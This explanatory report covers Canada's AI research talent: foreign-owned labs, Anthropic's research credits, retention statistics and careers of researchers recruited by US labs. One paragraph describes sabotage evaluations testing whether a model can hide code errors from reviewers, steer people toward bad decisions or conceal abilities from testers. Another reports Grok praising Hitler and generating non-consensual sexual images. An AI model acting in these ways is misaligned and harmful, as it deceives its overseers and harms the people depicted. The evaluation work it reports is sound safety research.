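Tenstorrent, a chip designer founded in Toronto in 2016, moved its headquarters to the United States in 2023 without being sold. McIntyre (2026) reports in *Tenstorrent is lobbying Ottawa for data-centre funding and sovereign AI contracts* that the company is now seeking federal money and contracts in Canada, arguing that its chips would make the country less dependent on foreign technology. In October 2026, Tenstorrent announced that it had raised US$1.5 billion at a valuation of US$6.2 billion.

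Tenstorrent has equipment in data centres in Markham and downtown Toronto, and its chips would give Canadian buyers an alternative to Nvidia, which has about 90 per cent of the market. But Tenstorrent is also an American company, so Canada would still depend on American suppliers. If Washington restricted exports of AI chips, Tenstorrent's Toronto origins would not exempt it.

The federal government is worried about such moves. At the launch of the AI for All strategy, the Prime Minister warned that slow adoption could leave "critical parts of our AI ecosystem under foreign control". Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says in the strategy that nearly 70 per cent of Canadian-led startups have headquarters abroad.

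Manley (2025), a former industry minister, cites a survey in which only 32.4 per cent of the "high-potential" Canadian-led startups launched in 2024 had their headquarters in Canada. The other 67.6 per cent had theirs abroad, a result the consultancy Bain gives as "two-thirds". The figures almost certainly come from Leaders Fund, a Toronto venture capital firm to which The Logic attributes the research.

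Leaders Fund studied 2,932 companies that had each raised at least US$1 million from investors between 2015 and 2024, according to Better Dwelling's *Canadians Leaving To Create Startups Abroad*. They were not all AI companies, and the sample leaves out the many startups that never raise that much. The figure of nearly 70 per cent abroad covers only companies launched in 2024, not all existing Canadian-led startups.

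For companies launched between 2015 and 2019, the share based in Canada was about 70 per cent, so the proportions seem to have reversed within a decade. The way Leaders Fund chose its companies may exaggerate the change. A startup launched in 2015 had up to ten years to raise US$1 million and enter the sample, while one launched in 2024 had only months. If startups raise money faster in the United States, as seems likely, the newest group will overrepresent companies that went there. There may well be a real decline, but its size is uncertain.

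Work can stay in Canada even when a company's headquarters is abroad. In a study of acquired Canadian companies, Research Money's *Canada’s structural “scale conversion problem” drives growing companies to foreign buyers* reports that most of the companies interviewed kept operating in Canada and many expanded, but leadership and strategic control almost always moved abroad. The foreign-owned labs are in much the same position, except that the acquired companies began as Canadian ones.

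### Anthropic's credits

On 14 July 2026, Anthropic committed C$10 million to Canadian research institutions. Eight recipients each receive C$1 million: Mila, the Vector Institute, Amii, the University of Toronto, Université Laval, the University of Saskatchewan, and the health institutions CHEO in Ottawa and the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health in Toronto. Anthropic will name others later.

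The support consists largely of credits for using Claude, as BetaKit's *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research* reports. Researchers send Claude questions or tasks, Anthropic's computers do the work, and the company deducts the price from the researchers' credit balance. The credits can't pay salaries or buy chips, and they don't give researchers access to the model's weights. They probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since the company sets the price.

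Amii and Vector both plan to use some of the credits for research on trust and safety, and Mila lists responsible AI among its topics, according to the announcement reprinted in the University of Saskatchewan's *USask to receive funding to advance Canadian AI research*. The sums are modest, since C$1 million divided among the 1,400 researchers and professors Bain counts at Mila comes to about C$700 each. Startups linked to the three institutes can also get US$5,000 each in credits, according to Hemmadi's *Anthropic commits $10M worth of Claude to Canadian research centres* (2026).

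Anthropic told BetaKit that it would have no control over the direction of the research or its findings. The rules at the University of Toronto are consistent with this. A university review panel chooses the projects, according to the Data Sciences Institute's *DSI to lead initiative awarding $1M in Anthropic Claude AI credits*. The Data Sciences Institute's *Claude API Credit Award* page sets out the terms:

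- A research project can receive up to $100,000, and one that uses only Anthropic's coding tool up to $10,000.
- Researchers have 12 months to spend the credits, after which the institute may take back what is left.
- Applicants must accept Anthropic's terms and describe how they will use AI safely.
- Anthropic does not train its models on what researchers send, but it keeps the data for a time, possibly outside Canada.
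- Recipients must present their findings at a university event and write a short report.

These conditions are light, and the institute adds no restrictions of its own on how researchers use the credits. But a group that depends on free access to Claude may still hesitate to publish something damaging about the model, even if nobody at Anthropic asks it not to. The University of Toronto's C$1 million may cover as few as ten large projects, so some groups could come to depend heavily on the credits.

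Access can also end without either side choosing it. In early June 2026, the Canadian government gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The United States then barred foreigners from using the model and later lifted the ban. A laboratory in Canada with its own chips and weights could have kept working during the ban.

### Are the laboratories good for Canada?

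The case for foreign-owned labs is clearest in Edmonton. They gave researchers well-paid work and plenty of compute without requiring them to emigrate, and they brought a few people back. Sutton, who is glad to be out of DeepMind, still says that "when industry is good, it kind of can't be beat".

Alberta had spent more than C$40 million over 15 years on the research behind DeepMind's Edmonton office, according to Health Cities (2017), and the office hired people trained with that money. Critics object that the public pays for the expertise and private owners abroad collect the benefit. The objection is weaker for the 2000s and early 2010s, when few Canadian employers wanted these researchers and Alberta's graduates went to London or Silicon Valley, or left the field. Compared with that, a foreign-owned lab in Edmonton was a clear gain. Now that Cohere and the startups are hiring, a new foreign-owned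 lab in Toronto might partly take people from Canadian companies.

Control is the more serious problem, and more Canadian research funding would not solve it. A foreign-owned lab can train students, publish safety research and advise the government, but its staff cannot decide whether the parent company releases a dangerous model or closes the office. Joint university posts like Sutton's limit the damage from a closure, because the researcher still has a job in Canada.

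Pineau came closest to being an exception, since she ran one of the world's largest corporate AI research groups from Montreal. But her authority came from her job at Meta, and Canada had no say in who would replace her when she resigned.

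## Counting researchers: how many stay and how many leave

National figures on how many AI researchers stay in Canada and how many leave come from samples, job profiles and publication records, because tracing every researcher would be a huge job. A reporter could find out where the 27 staff of DeepMind's Edmonton office went when it closed, but that was a small group. The national figures differ on whether Canada is gaining or losing researchers, partly because they cover different people.

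### Stock, flow and retention

A country's stock of researchers is the number working there on a given date. A flow is the number who cross the border in one direction over a period such as a year, and net flow is arrivals minus departures. The retention rate is the share of people trained in a country who still work there at a later date.

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI researchers, and its universities award 100 doctorates this year. Sixty of the new graduates leave, including eight of the ten best, and 80 researchers arrive from abroad. The net inflow is 20, and the stock of researchers grows to 1,120 if nobody retires. A minister could truthfully say that the country attracts more researchers than it loses, even though it kept only 40 per cent of its new graduates and two of the ten best.

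Who is right about the country's prospects depends on how good the 80 arrivals are. If a dozen of them are as good as the eight who left, the country has gained from the exchange. A brain drain is a lasting net loss of skilled people, so a low retention rate alone does not show one. Departures would have to exceed arrivals year after year, among people of similar ability.

Retention rates also depend on when researchers are counted. A graduate who spends four years in California and then returns to Canada counts as lost after two years and as retained after ten. Geography also affects the rates, because a researcher who moves from Texas to Boston stays in the American figures, while one who makes the much shorter move from Toronto to Boston drops out of the Canadian ones. Canada would probably have a lower retention rate than the United States even if researchers in both countries were equally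 willing to move.

The best way to measure retention is to follow graduates for many years. *Is the US Giving Away Its Edge?* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for the United States with data from 1980 to 2024. It found that 25 per cent of scientifically active people with American doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics left the country within 15 years. The share was higher in AI, but the overall share has been stable for decades. So even the United States, which has the most AI researchers outside China, routinely loses a quarter or more of these graduates.

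### Canada's share of the "most elite"

The best-known figures on Canada come from *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) by MacroPolo, part of the Paulson Institute, a Chicago think tank. The tracker covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It classes all of them as "top-tier", roughly the best 20 per cent of the field, and those whose papers the conference chose for oral presentation as the "most elite", about the top 2 per cent.

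The share of the most elite group of AI researchers working in Canada fell from 10 per cent in 2019 to 3 per cent in 2022 (Hemmadi, 2024, *Canada may be losing ground in AI research race, analysis suggests*). The American share fell less steeply, from 65 to 57 per cent.

The 2022 figure has no sampling error. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, the think tank looked up all 955 authors on that year's 190 oral papers, so Canada's 3 per cent was about 29 people. But one conference is a noisy measure of a country's strength, because reviewers might have picked a rather different set of papers.

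The comparison with 2019 is also weaker than it looks, because NeurIPS was much more selective that year. It chose about 0.5 per cent of submitted papers for oral presentation in 2019 and 1.8 per cent in 2022, which implies only about 33 oral papers in 2019. If those papers had as many authors each as the others MacroPolo examined, the elite group was about 130 people, and Canada's 10 per cent was about 13.

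The number of elite authors in Canada therefore probably doubled while the country's share fell by two-thirds. The increase isn't good news in itself, because the conference had become less selective. But the contrast shows how fragile the 2019 share was, since a single paper with five authors in Canada would have added about four percentage points to it.

China's growth accounts for part of the fall. Its share of the elite group rose from almost nothing to 12 per cent. Elissa Strome, who directs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that the data are "really a story about China". Hemmadi notes that some of the rise may reflect changes in how many Chinese researchers took part in NeurIPS.

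The arrival of Chinese authors can account for the fall in the American share, but for only about one of the seven points that Canada lost. If Chinese authors make up 12 per cent of the group and everyone else keeps their relative position, every other country's share shrinks to 88 per cent of what it was. The American share would fall from 65 to 57 per cent, as it did, and Canada's from 10 to 8.8 per cent.

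Foreign-owned labs complicate the count further. MacroPolo records both the country where an author works and the country where the employer has its headquarters. A Google researcher in Montreal counts toward Canada on the first measure and the United States on the second. Canada's share includes so few people that reclassifying ten of them would change it by a percentage point.

### Where Canada's graduates went

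MacroPolo also traced where people with Canadian graduate degrees worked. In 2019, half worked in Canada and a quarter in the United States. In 2022, 37.5 per cent worked in Canada and 43.8 per cent in the United States.

These figures probably describe the wider top-tier group, because MacroPolo's chart of career paths covers that group. For 2022, the think tank randomly sampled 186 papers with 867 authors, only a few of whom had trained in Canada.

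Hemmadi gives the percentages without headcounts, but the percentages limit the possible group sizes. The first share is three-eighths, and the second is seven-sixteenths after rounding. In any group smaller than 250, both can be right only if the number of people is a multiple of 16. The smallest such group has six people in Canada, seven in the United States and three elsewhere.

The Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples, shows how little 16 people can establish. It gives the range of true rates that fit reasonably well with what the sample shows. If a share *p* of *n* people stayed, the 95 per cent interval runs between the two values of

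(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

For six people out of 16, the middle of the interval is 39.9 per cent and it extends 21.4 points either way, from about 18 to 61 per cent. Larger groups would narrow it:

| Canadian-trained people in the sample | In Canada | 95% interval | In the US | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 18–61% | 7 | 23–67% |
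| 32 | 12 | 23–55% | 14 | 28–61% |
| 48 | 18 | 25–52% | 21 | 31–58% |

The 2019 retention rate of 50 per cent falls inside the interval for all three group sizes, so the apparent drop may be chance. The 2019 figure is also uncertain. If both groups had 16 people, the number who stayed fell from eight to six. Two groups of that size would differ by at least two people more often than not, even if the underlying rate had not changed.

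The rise in the American share is harder to attribute to chance. If each year's group had 48 people, chance alone would produce a change that large less than one time in ten, but if each had 16, chance could easily explain it.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. MacroPolo picked papers at random rather than people. Co-authors often studied together or work for the same employer, so four co-authors from one Toronto research group tell us less about Canadian graduates in general than four unrelated researchers would.

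The figures are stronger evidence that many graduates leave than that departures have increased. Even at the upper end of the widest interval for the share who stayed, nearly four in ten had left.

Despite this, more of MacroPolo's elite group worked in Canada (3 per cent) than had done their undergraduate degree there (about 2 per cent). Foreign graduate students may explain much of the difference. Someone who moves from Tehran to Toronto for a doctorate and presents a paper at NeurIPS counts as an import. If she then joins a company in California, she lowers Canada's retention rate, even though she did research in Canada during her degree.

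MacroPolo's data stop at the NeurIPS conference of December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they don't cover how the hiring boom that followed affected Canada.

### What newer data show

Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, has two more recent measures of researchers' movements, and they point in opposite directions. The first, in the research chapter of its *AI Index Report 2026*, uses data from a company called Zeki, which identifies people by their visible work, such as research papers, datasets and new models. Zeki counts 31,450 top AI authors and inventors in Canada in 2025.

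This group is much broader than MacroPolo's, and only about 37 per cent of its Canadian members have a doctorate. Canada has 76 of these people per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 65 in the United States.

Canada gained many such people around 2020, but by 2025 its net flow had fallen to −7.1. That figure is a 12-month rolling average, apparently of monthly numbers, which would mean Canada was losing about 85 people a year, or 0.3 per cent of its total. If the figure is annual, Canada lost about seven. The change from gain to loss is worth watching, but either loss is far too small to count as an exodus.

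The American net inflow fell over the same period, from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, so a stronger pull from the United States isn't the obvious explanation. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* describes the decline as an 89 per cent drop since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, but the chart behind the claim shows net flow, so part of the drop could come from more people leaving. Net flows also don't show where people moved from or to, so American companies could have hired more Canadians while hiring fewer people from India or Europe.

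The report's second measure uses LinkedIn profiles. Stanford HAI found that Canada had a net gain of 1.23 AI workers for every 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2025, almost the same as the American figure of 1.22. About 1 per cent of Canadian members count as AI talent, so the gain equalled roughly 1.2 per cent of the country's AI workforce. Another chart in the same chapter seems to put Canada's net gain at only 0.07 per 10,000 members.

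The two measures may both be right. LinkedIn covers many engineers and other staff who never publish a paper or release a model, whereas Zeki counts only people with some visible output. Canada could be attracting people who use AI at work while losing a small number of those who develop it. LinkedIn's data also depends on people updating their profiles, and someone who has just moved for a new job is more likely to do that than someone who stayed.

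Researchers in general are moving between countries less. *Top Talent Tracker* (2026), from the consultancy BCG, found that international moves by people with doctorates in all fields fell by 19 per cent in a year, and that English-speaking countries were losing ground to continental Europe. Among top-tier AI researchers, the share working outside their home country had already fallen by 13 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, to 42 per cent, according to MacroPolo. If Canada's best graduates have become more likely to leave, they are going against the trend.

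*Total number of AI PhD graduates in US and Canada* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023), a common source on doctorates, cannot show how many AI researchers stay in Canada and how many leave. Its data come from a survey of university computing departments and combine the two countries, so the total doesn't change when a Montreal graduate takes a job in Seattle.

Other figures cover movement in only one direction. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research (SRSR)* (2025), a set of briefing notes for the minister responsible for AI, says that the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs include more than 50 leading researchers recruited from abroad since 2017. That is an achievement for a programme with just over 120 chairs at the time. But it is an inflow of about six people a year, and calculating the net flow would require subtracting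 the professors who left.

*The list tracking Canada's tech exodus* (McLauchlan, 2026) describes the Dominion List, a venture capitalist's database of 552 companies that people with a Canadian connection have built in the United States. Together, the companies have raised more than US$600 billion. Citizenship, birthplace or education counts as a connection, so the list can include a founder who left Canada as a baby, or an American who went to McGill. It covers technology companies of all kinds, and it does not subtract the foreigners who build companies in Canada. The list is better evidence of where founders find money than of where AI researchers work.

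### Second, third or fifth in the world

Canadian officials and journalists often cite Canada's world ranking in AI, which they put anywhere from second to fifth. Most of these rankings have some basis, but they measure different things.

*AI Is Not Rocket Science* (2025), by Leyton-Brown, Heeren and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of British Columbia, says that Canada is second and has 10 per cent of the world's top-tier AI researchers. It credits the OECD, which published the ranking in 2024. The 10 per cent figure matches MacroPolo's for 2019 and probably comes from it. If so, the figure was six years out of date when the paper used it in October 2025. By then, MacroPolo had already published the figure of 3 per cent.

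Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada uses "third" in a ranking of research groups, not countries. Its notes place the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs third in impact per researcher, behind Google and a Max Planck institute in Germany and ahead of Stanford and MIT. The chairs are professors whom CIFAR picked because they were outstanding. If the ranking compares them with everyone who does AI research at Stanford, it is hardly fair, since Stanford would also do better if only its best researchers were counted.

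The press version is vaguer, because the headline of Sandle's *Canada's AI talent advantage* (2026) ranks Canada third in the world, despite far lower spending than the United States, without specifying what the ranking is based on.

The department's notes cite Stanford HAI's 2025 index as ranking Canada fifth in highly cited AI publications. The 2026 edition appears to put Canada ninth, with five of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024. The fifth-place country had nine, so a few papers can move a country several places. Canada also ranks fifth in Zeki's count of authors and inventors, behind the United States, India, Germany and the United Kingdom. Zeki leaves out China, and including it would almost certainly push Canada down to sixth.

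| Canada's rank | What it measures | Year of the data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Top-tier researchers | Probably 2019 | Leyton-Brown and colleagues |
| Third | Impact per researcher of the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, among research groups | Cited in 2025 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| Fifth | Highly cited AI publications | Cited in 2025 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
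| Fifth | AI authors and inventors, without China | 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| Sixth | AI authors and inventors per inhabitant, without China | 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| Ninth | Papers among the 100 most cited | 2024 | Stanford HAI |

CIFAR also reports shares of papers, which are easy to mistake for shares of people. Researchers with ties to the three national AI institutes accounted for nearly 5 per cent of the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2023, according to *AI Canada! Premier global AI conference includes strong Canadian representation* (Sandusky, 2023). For 2024, *Canadian research on full display at NeurIPS 2024 conference* (Brooks, 2024) gives a total of nearly 200 papers.

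CIFAR's figure is better than MacroPolo's 3 per cent of elite authors a year earlier, but the difference doesn't show a recovery because the two are counted differently. CIFAR's figure covers all accepted papers, not only those chosen for oral presentation. It may also give Canada full credit for a paper by one Montreal professor and nine Californians, whereas a headcount would give Canada a tenth. To avoid this problem, MacroPolo divides each paper equally among its authors when it ranks institutions.

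### Who goes to the frontier labs

The moves that matter most for frontier research may barely change a national total. Suppose Canadian universities award 300 AI doctorates in a year and 30 of the graduates join frontier labs in California. Canada's retention rate falls by only ten points, and arrivals could easily offset the departures in the total. But if those 30 would otherwise have been the next decade's leading professors in Toronto and Montreal, the loss is much greater than one would infer from the statistics.

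A useful study would start with everyone who completed an AI doctorate in Canada in a given year, and record their employer and place of work one, five and ten years later. It would count how many worked for frontier labs and how many returned to Canada after leaving. It would also separate research from other jobs, because a graduate who sells Claude to banks works for a frontier lab but doesn't do frontier research.

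The same moves should also be counted as a share of the labs' hiring. If a lab hired 1,000 researchers that year, the 30 Canadians would be 3 per cent of its hires. They could be a serious loss to Canada and still have little influence over what the company does.

None of the studies described so far measures this. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Private-Sector AI Indicators* cover a similar subject, since they estimate individual companies' AI workforces. But the observatory last updated its workforce data in late 2024, and it warns users to treat the figures for companies outside the United States with "extreme caution".

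Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, come closer in method to a count of who stays and who leaves. They used a database of about 535 million employment records to follow people in AI jobs from one company to the next between 2010 and 2022. They found that moves had become more concentrated, with the 10 per cent of companies that attracted the most AI workers receiving 73 per cent of moves in 2022, up from 56 per cent in 2010.

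The study by Li and colleagues covers companies with headquarters in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, and only moves within each of those regions. A researcher who left Cohere for OpenAI would not appear in it. To apply the method to Canada, they would have to include moves across the border and people who go straight from a university to a company. Joint posts would also complicate the count. AI World counted authors' affiliations at NeurIPS and found that many leading researchers now work for a university and a major AI lab at the same time.

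They would also have to count transfers within a company, which their method leaves out because it treats a parent company and all its offices as one employer. If Google moved ten researchers from Montreal to Mountain View, Canada would lose ten frontier-lab researchers, but the data would show no move.

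## How American labs have recruited from Canada

National figures show where researchers end up, but not who recruited them or what ties they kept. Individual careers show some of this, and few can be classed simply as "stayed" or "left". American labs have bought a company to get its three researchers, hired students straight from their doctorates, and hired professors on leave from their universities. One lab made a professor a co-founder. Others opened offices in Toronto for people who wanted to keep their university posts. Canada's loss varies a good deal between these routes, because some leave the researcher with a Canadian job to go back to.

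### The auction of DNNresearch

In autumn 2012, the Chinese internet company Baidu offered Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever US$12 million to work in Beijing. Hinton turned it down, but the offer made him wonder what the three of them were worth. After talking to lawyers and acquisition experts, he decided they would auction themselves, as Metz, Weise and colleagues recount in *Ego, fear and money* (2023).

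To have something to sell, they formed DNNresearch, a company with no products. They auctioned it at a casino in Lake Tahoe during that year's NeurIPS conference. Companies will pay far more to acquire a firm than to hire its staff. Hinton put the difference at about ten times, according to *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, TeamDay's summary of his 2025 conversation with Google's chief scientist.

Four companies bid: Baidu, Google, Microsoft, and DeepMind, then a young independent company in London. DeepMind soon dropped out. Microsoft quit when the price passed US$30 million, came back at US$37 million, and quit again. Baidu and Google kept bidding up to US$44 million. The three researchers hoped to join Google, so they ended the auction there, although neither bidder had dropped out.

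The price came to nearly US$15 million a person, and two of the three were students. The total price was more than 17 times what CIFAR had committed in 2004 to five years of its neural-network programme. Stopping the bidding early probably cost the three men money, but it let them choose an American owner themselves. Although this became the most famous case of an American company buying Canadian talent, a Chinese company might have won if they had simply taken the highest bid.

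The University of Toronto announced the sale in 2013 in *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*, without giving the price. Krizhevsky and Sutskever would move to Google, and Hinton would divide his time between the university and Google, working partly in Google's Toronto office and for several months a year in California. Google would support his graduate students, who would stay in the university's computer science department and keep their academic freedom. Google had also just given his group $600,000. Hinton said he was glad "to keep my research here in Toronto".

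Hinton had already worked at Google under Jeff Dean, as what Jacobs (2025) calls a "64-year-old intern" in *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*. He stayed at Google part-time for ten years, and in that period he also helped to set up the Vector Institute. He resigned in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and is now professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. Google has since given the university $10 million towards a chair in his name, and the university matched the gift, according to its student newspaper, The Varsity (2026). Krizhevsky left Google in 2017.

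Microsoft's 2017 purchase of Maluuba was also largely a way to hire researchers, although that laboratory stayed in Montreal. BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026) reports that Maluuba's founders launched another startup in July, Skyfall AI, which aims to build AI that can run a company.

### Students who left after their doctorates

Sutskever moved to Canada from Israel with his family at 16 and earned all three of his degrees at the University of Toronto, the last in 2013, the year he joined Google. At the end of 2015 he left to co-found OpenAI, where he was chief scientist during the work that led to ChatGPT. In November 2023 he and other members of the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal, and Altman returned.

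Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. The company plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe AI more capable than people. Investors nonetheless reportedly valued it at US$32 billion in 2025, and Nvidia announced in July 2026 that it would invest US$5 billion. Sutskever became the company's chief executive in 2025. He has worked almost entirely outside Canada since graduating, though the University of Toronto gave him an honorary doctorate in 2025.

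The University of Toronto still counts Sutskever as part of its community. Its *7 U of T community members named in Observer A.I. Power Index* lists the people with Toronto ties among the 100 whom the magazine considered most influential in AI in 2025. Sutskever ranked highest of the seven, at 12th. The other six were Hinton, the three founders of Cohere, and two professors, Raquel Urtasun and Sanja Fidler. All six held a university post or ran a Toronto company, which is a better result for Canada than talk of an exodus would suggest. But the founders and professors on such a list are unusual, so the list is weak evidence of where ordinary graduates go.

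Ian Goodfellow, an American, studied at Stanford and then moved to Montreal for a doctorate with Bengio. As a student there in 2014, he invented generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake pictures and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones, so that each improves by competing with the other. This was the leading method of generating images for several years. Google hired Goodfellow when he finished his doctorate. He went to OpenAI in 2016, back to Google in 2017, to Apple in 2019 and to DeepMind in 2022.

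Some researchers left Canada for university posts and joined companies later. Salakhutdinov, the former bank employee whom Hinton brought back into research, became a professor at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh and for a time also directed AI research at Apple. Nando de Freitas, who had taught at the University of British Columbia since 2001, left for Oxford, then worked for DeepMind and later Microsoft AI. A study limited to graduates' first jobs would miss both men's moves into industry.

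### Professors on leave

A professor can work for an American lab without resigning from a Canadian university. Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, computer scientists at the University of Toronto, each went to Anthropic to work on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making models behave as their developers intend.

Grosse, who kept his professorship in Toronto, worked on tracing a model's answers back to its training data. His group used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if the training data contained one more copy of a particular document. The method approximates this effect from the finished model, because retraining a large model for every document would take far too long. In 2023 the group applied it to models with up to 52 billion weights. The smaller models' answers depended mostly on documents that shared their wording, while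 the largest model's answers depended more on documents with a related meaning. The method could help researchers find out why a model said something alarming.

Duvenaud went to Anthropic in 2023 and led a team that designed evaluations for sabotage. The team tested whether a model could slip errors into computer code without a reviewer noticing, push a person towards a bad business decision, or hide a dangerous ability from its testers. By early 2025 he was back at the University of Toronto. In June 2026 he was recruiting students there through a web page, *How to join my research group*. On it he also recommended another supervisor, Tim Rudner, who was due to start in Toronto that autumn and was "probably taking lots of students".

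In July 2026 OpenAI recruited Jacob Tsimerman, a Toronto mathematics professor. He had just won the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, partly for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, which connects geometry with number theory. He was the first winner to work at a Canadian institution, according to the University of Toronto's *‘Nobel Prize of mathematics’*. At the press conference after his win, he announced that he was going to San Francisco to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

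BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (2026) reports that Tsimerman had already co-written a paper, the year before, on ways AI might kill most or all of humanity. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, compared the appointment to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". Ambrogioni may be underrating how much of the field is now mathematical, though it's fair to ask whether a lab will use what makes Tsimerman exceptional.

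Reports differ on whether he has left for good. BetaKit wrote that he was leaving the university, while the Toronto Star described the move as a leave. The podcast TOE, which interviewed him ten days after the award, says he is leaving academia "temporarily". He has left and come back before. After his first degree in Toronto, he took a doctorate at Princeton and a research post at Harvard, so anyone counting Toronto's graduates in 2012 would have listed him among those who had left Canada.

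### Jimmy Ba and xAI

Jimmy Ba earned all his degrees in Toronto, where Hinton was one of his supervisors. He is best known for Adam, a method of training neural networks that is one of the standard choices, according to the Vector Institute's profile *Jimmy Ba*. Ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to its calculated effect on the error. Adam keeps a running average of those effects for each weight and divides that average by their typical size, so a weight whose effect is small but consistent still changes at a useful pace.

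The university hired Ba in 2018, and he became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair the same year. In 2023 Elon Musk recruited him as one of the 12 founders of xAI, the American company that makes the chatbot Grok. Two of the other founders, Tony Wu and Guodong Zhang, had finished their doctorates at the same university that year, so a quarter of the founding team came from there.

Ba kept his Canadian posts. In 2024 CIFAR listed him as a chair "on leave" (*Jimmy Ba*), and The Varsity reported that he continued to supervise graduate students in Toronto throughout his time at xAI. The university treated the appointment as good publicity, reporting in a November 2025 release that the news that Ba was working with Musk had generated 141 media hits.

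At xAI, Ba reported directly to Musk and ran a large part of the company. He was in charge of research, safety and the business with corporate customers in the summer of 2025, when Grok praised Hitler and made violent sexual threats after Musk had ordered a change meant to make it more "politically incorrect". By the new year, Wu and Zhang had taken over most of Ba's responsibilities, including safety. Grok was by then producing sexualised images of real people without their consent, including images of children, and several countries opened criminal investigations.

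Wu announced his departure on 9 February 2026 and Ba followed a day later, leaving xAI with six of its 12 founders. The Varsity describes the Toronto researchers as ousted, but Nolan (2026) writes in *X-odus* that the exact reasons are unclear and notes that Ba thanked Musk and promised to stay close "as a friend of the team". Zhang left in March. The Financial Times reported that Musk had blamed him for problems with the company's coding product, and Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) quotes Musk as saying that xAI "was not built right first time around".

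In March 2026 Ba was still a professor in Toronto. Zhang launched another startup, Epochal, with two other xAI co-founders. Its first system lets AI agents browse the web as it was on a past date (Constantin, 2026, *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future*). Presumably the agents can then practise forecasting events whose outcomes are already known.

### Offices for people who would not move

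Uber hired Raquel Urtasun, a professor in Toronto, in 2017 to lead research on self-driving cars. She stayed in Toronto because Uber opened an office there for her to run. She kept her university post, and several of her students joined her at Uber. At the end of 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, an American competitor. Instead of joining Aurora, Urtasun founded Waabi in Toronto in 2021 to build self-driving trucks, and Uber later invested in Waabi.

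Sanja Fidler took a similar path, leading Nvidia's AI laboratory in Toronto from 2018 and becoming a vice-president of the company while remaining an associate professor at the university. In August 2026 she left Nvidia and launched Veeda AI with two longtime Nvidia colleagues. Veeda builds simulations of the physical world in which robots can learn. It has raised US$90 million from investors including Radical Ventures of Toronto and Khosla Ventures of California, according to BetaKit's *Former Nvidia lab leader Sanja Fidler launches Veeda AI* (2026).

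DeepMind had the same arrangement with Sutton in Edmonton, as did Facebook with Pineau in Montreal. The parent company gets a well-known researcher, who attracts students and junior staff, and in return it accepts a laboratory far from headquarters. Urtasun and Fidler, like Sutton, had professorships to fall back on, and investors were willing to fund their startups. A junior researcher in the same office might have neither a professorship nor willing investors.

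### Recruiting in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recruiting happens at NeurIPS, as it did in 2012. At the December 2025 conference in San Diego, companies and investors held parties for promising researchers in Michelin-starred restaurants and on a decommissioned aircraft carrier. Large technology companies and trading firms had the largest booths, where recruiters talked to students about internships and first jobs. Hemmadi (2025) reports in *There's more to the AI talent wars than chasing superintelligence* that people who already had jobs tried not to be seen taking a competitor's free gifts.

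Investors also go to the conference, partly to find researchers who might start companies, as Hemmadi describes in *What an investor does at the world's biggest AI research conference* (2026). A student from Toronto or Montreal with a well-received paper can therefore meet a venture capitalist and people from an American lab and a Canadian bank on the same afternoon, without any of them having to visit Canada.

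The labs most want people who have already worked on a large commercial model. Few university groups can offer that experience, so the labs value a new graduate much less than someone who has spent two years at a rival, and they offer the largest pay packages to experienced people. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of US$100 million, a claim that a Meta executive called an exaggeration. Hemmadi writes of multimillion-dollar salaries for star researchers. These sums do not show what a typical Canadian graduate earns, because companies rarely publish their offers and the press reports the exceptional ones.

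Big offers don't guarantee a secure job either. Meta committed hundreds of millions of dollars to hiring researchers, yet some of the people it laid off in October 2025 had just joined. Sara Hooker, who had led Cohere's research arm, expects companies with an interesting problem to do better than those that offer only money. "What happens after a year when all those initial paycheques kick in?" she asked. Hooker has a stake in that prediction because she left Cohere to co-found Adaption, a San Francisco startup that is trying to hire from the large companies.

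Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all recruited from Toronto's small circle of machine-learning professors and their students. These cases are not a sound basis for ranking the labs or concluding that they prefer Toronto to Montreal or Edmonton, because reporters follow founders and prizewinners. A lab could hire 20 little-known graduates from Mila without anyone writing about it.

### Moves in the other direction

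Joelle Pineau, who had run Meta's AI research from Montreal, joined Cohere as chief AI officer in August 2025, three months after leaving Meta. Her work there includes the company's AI agents for businesses.

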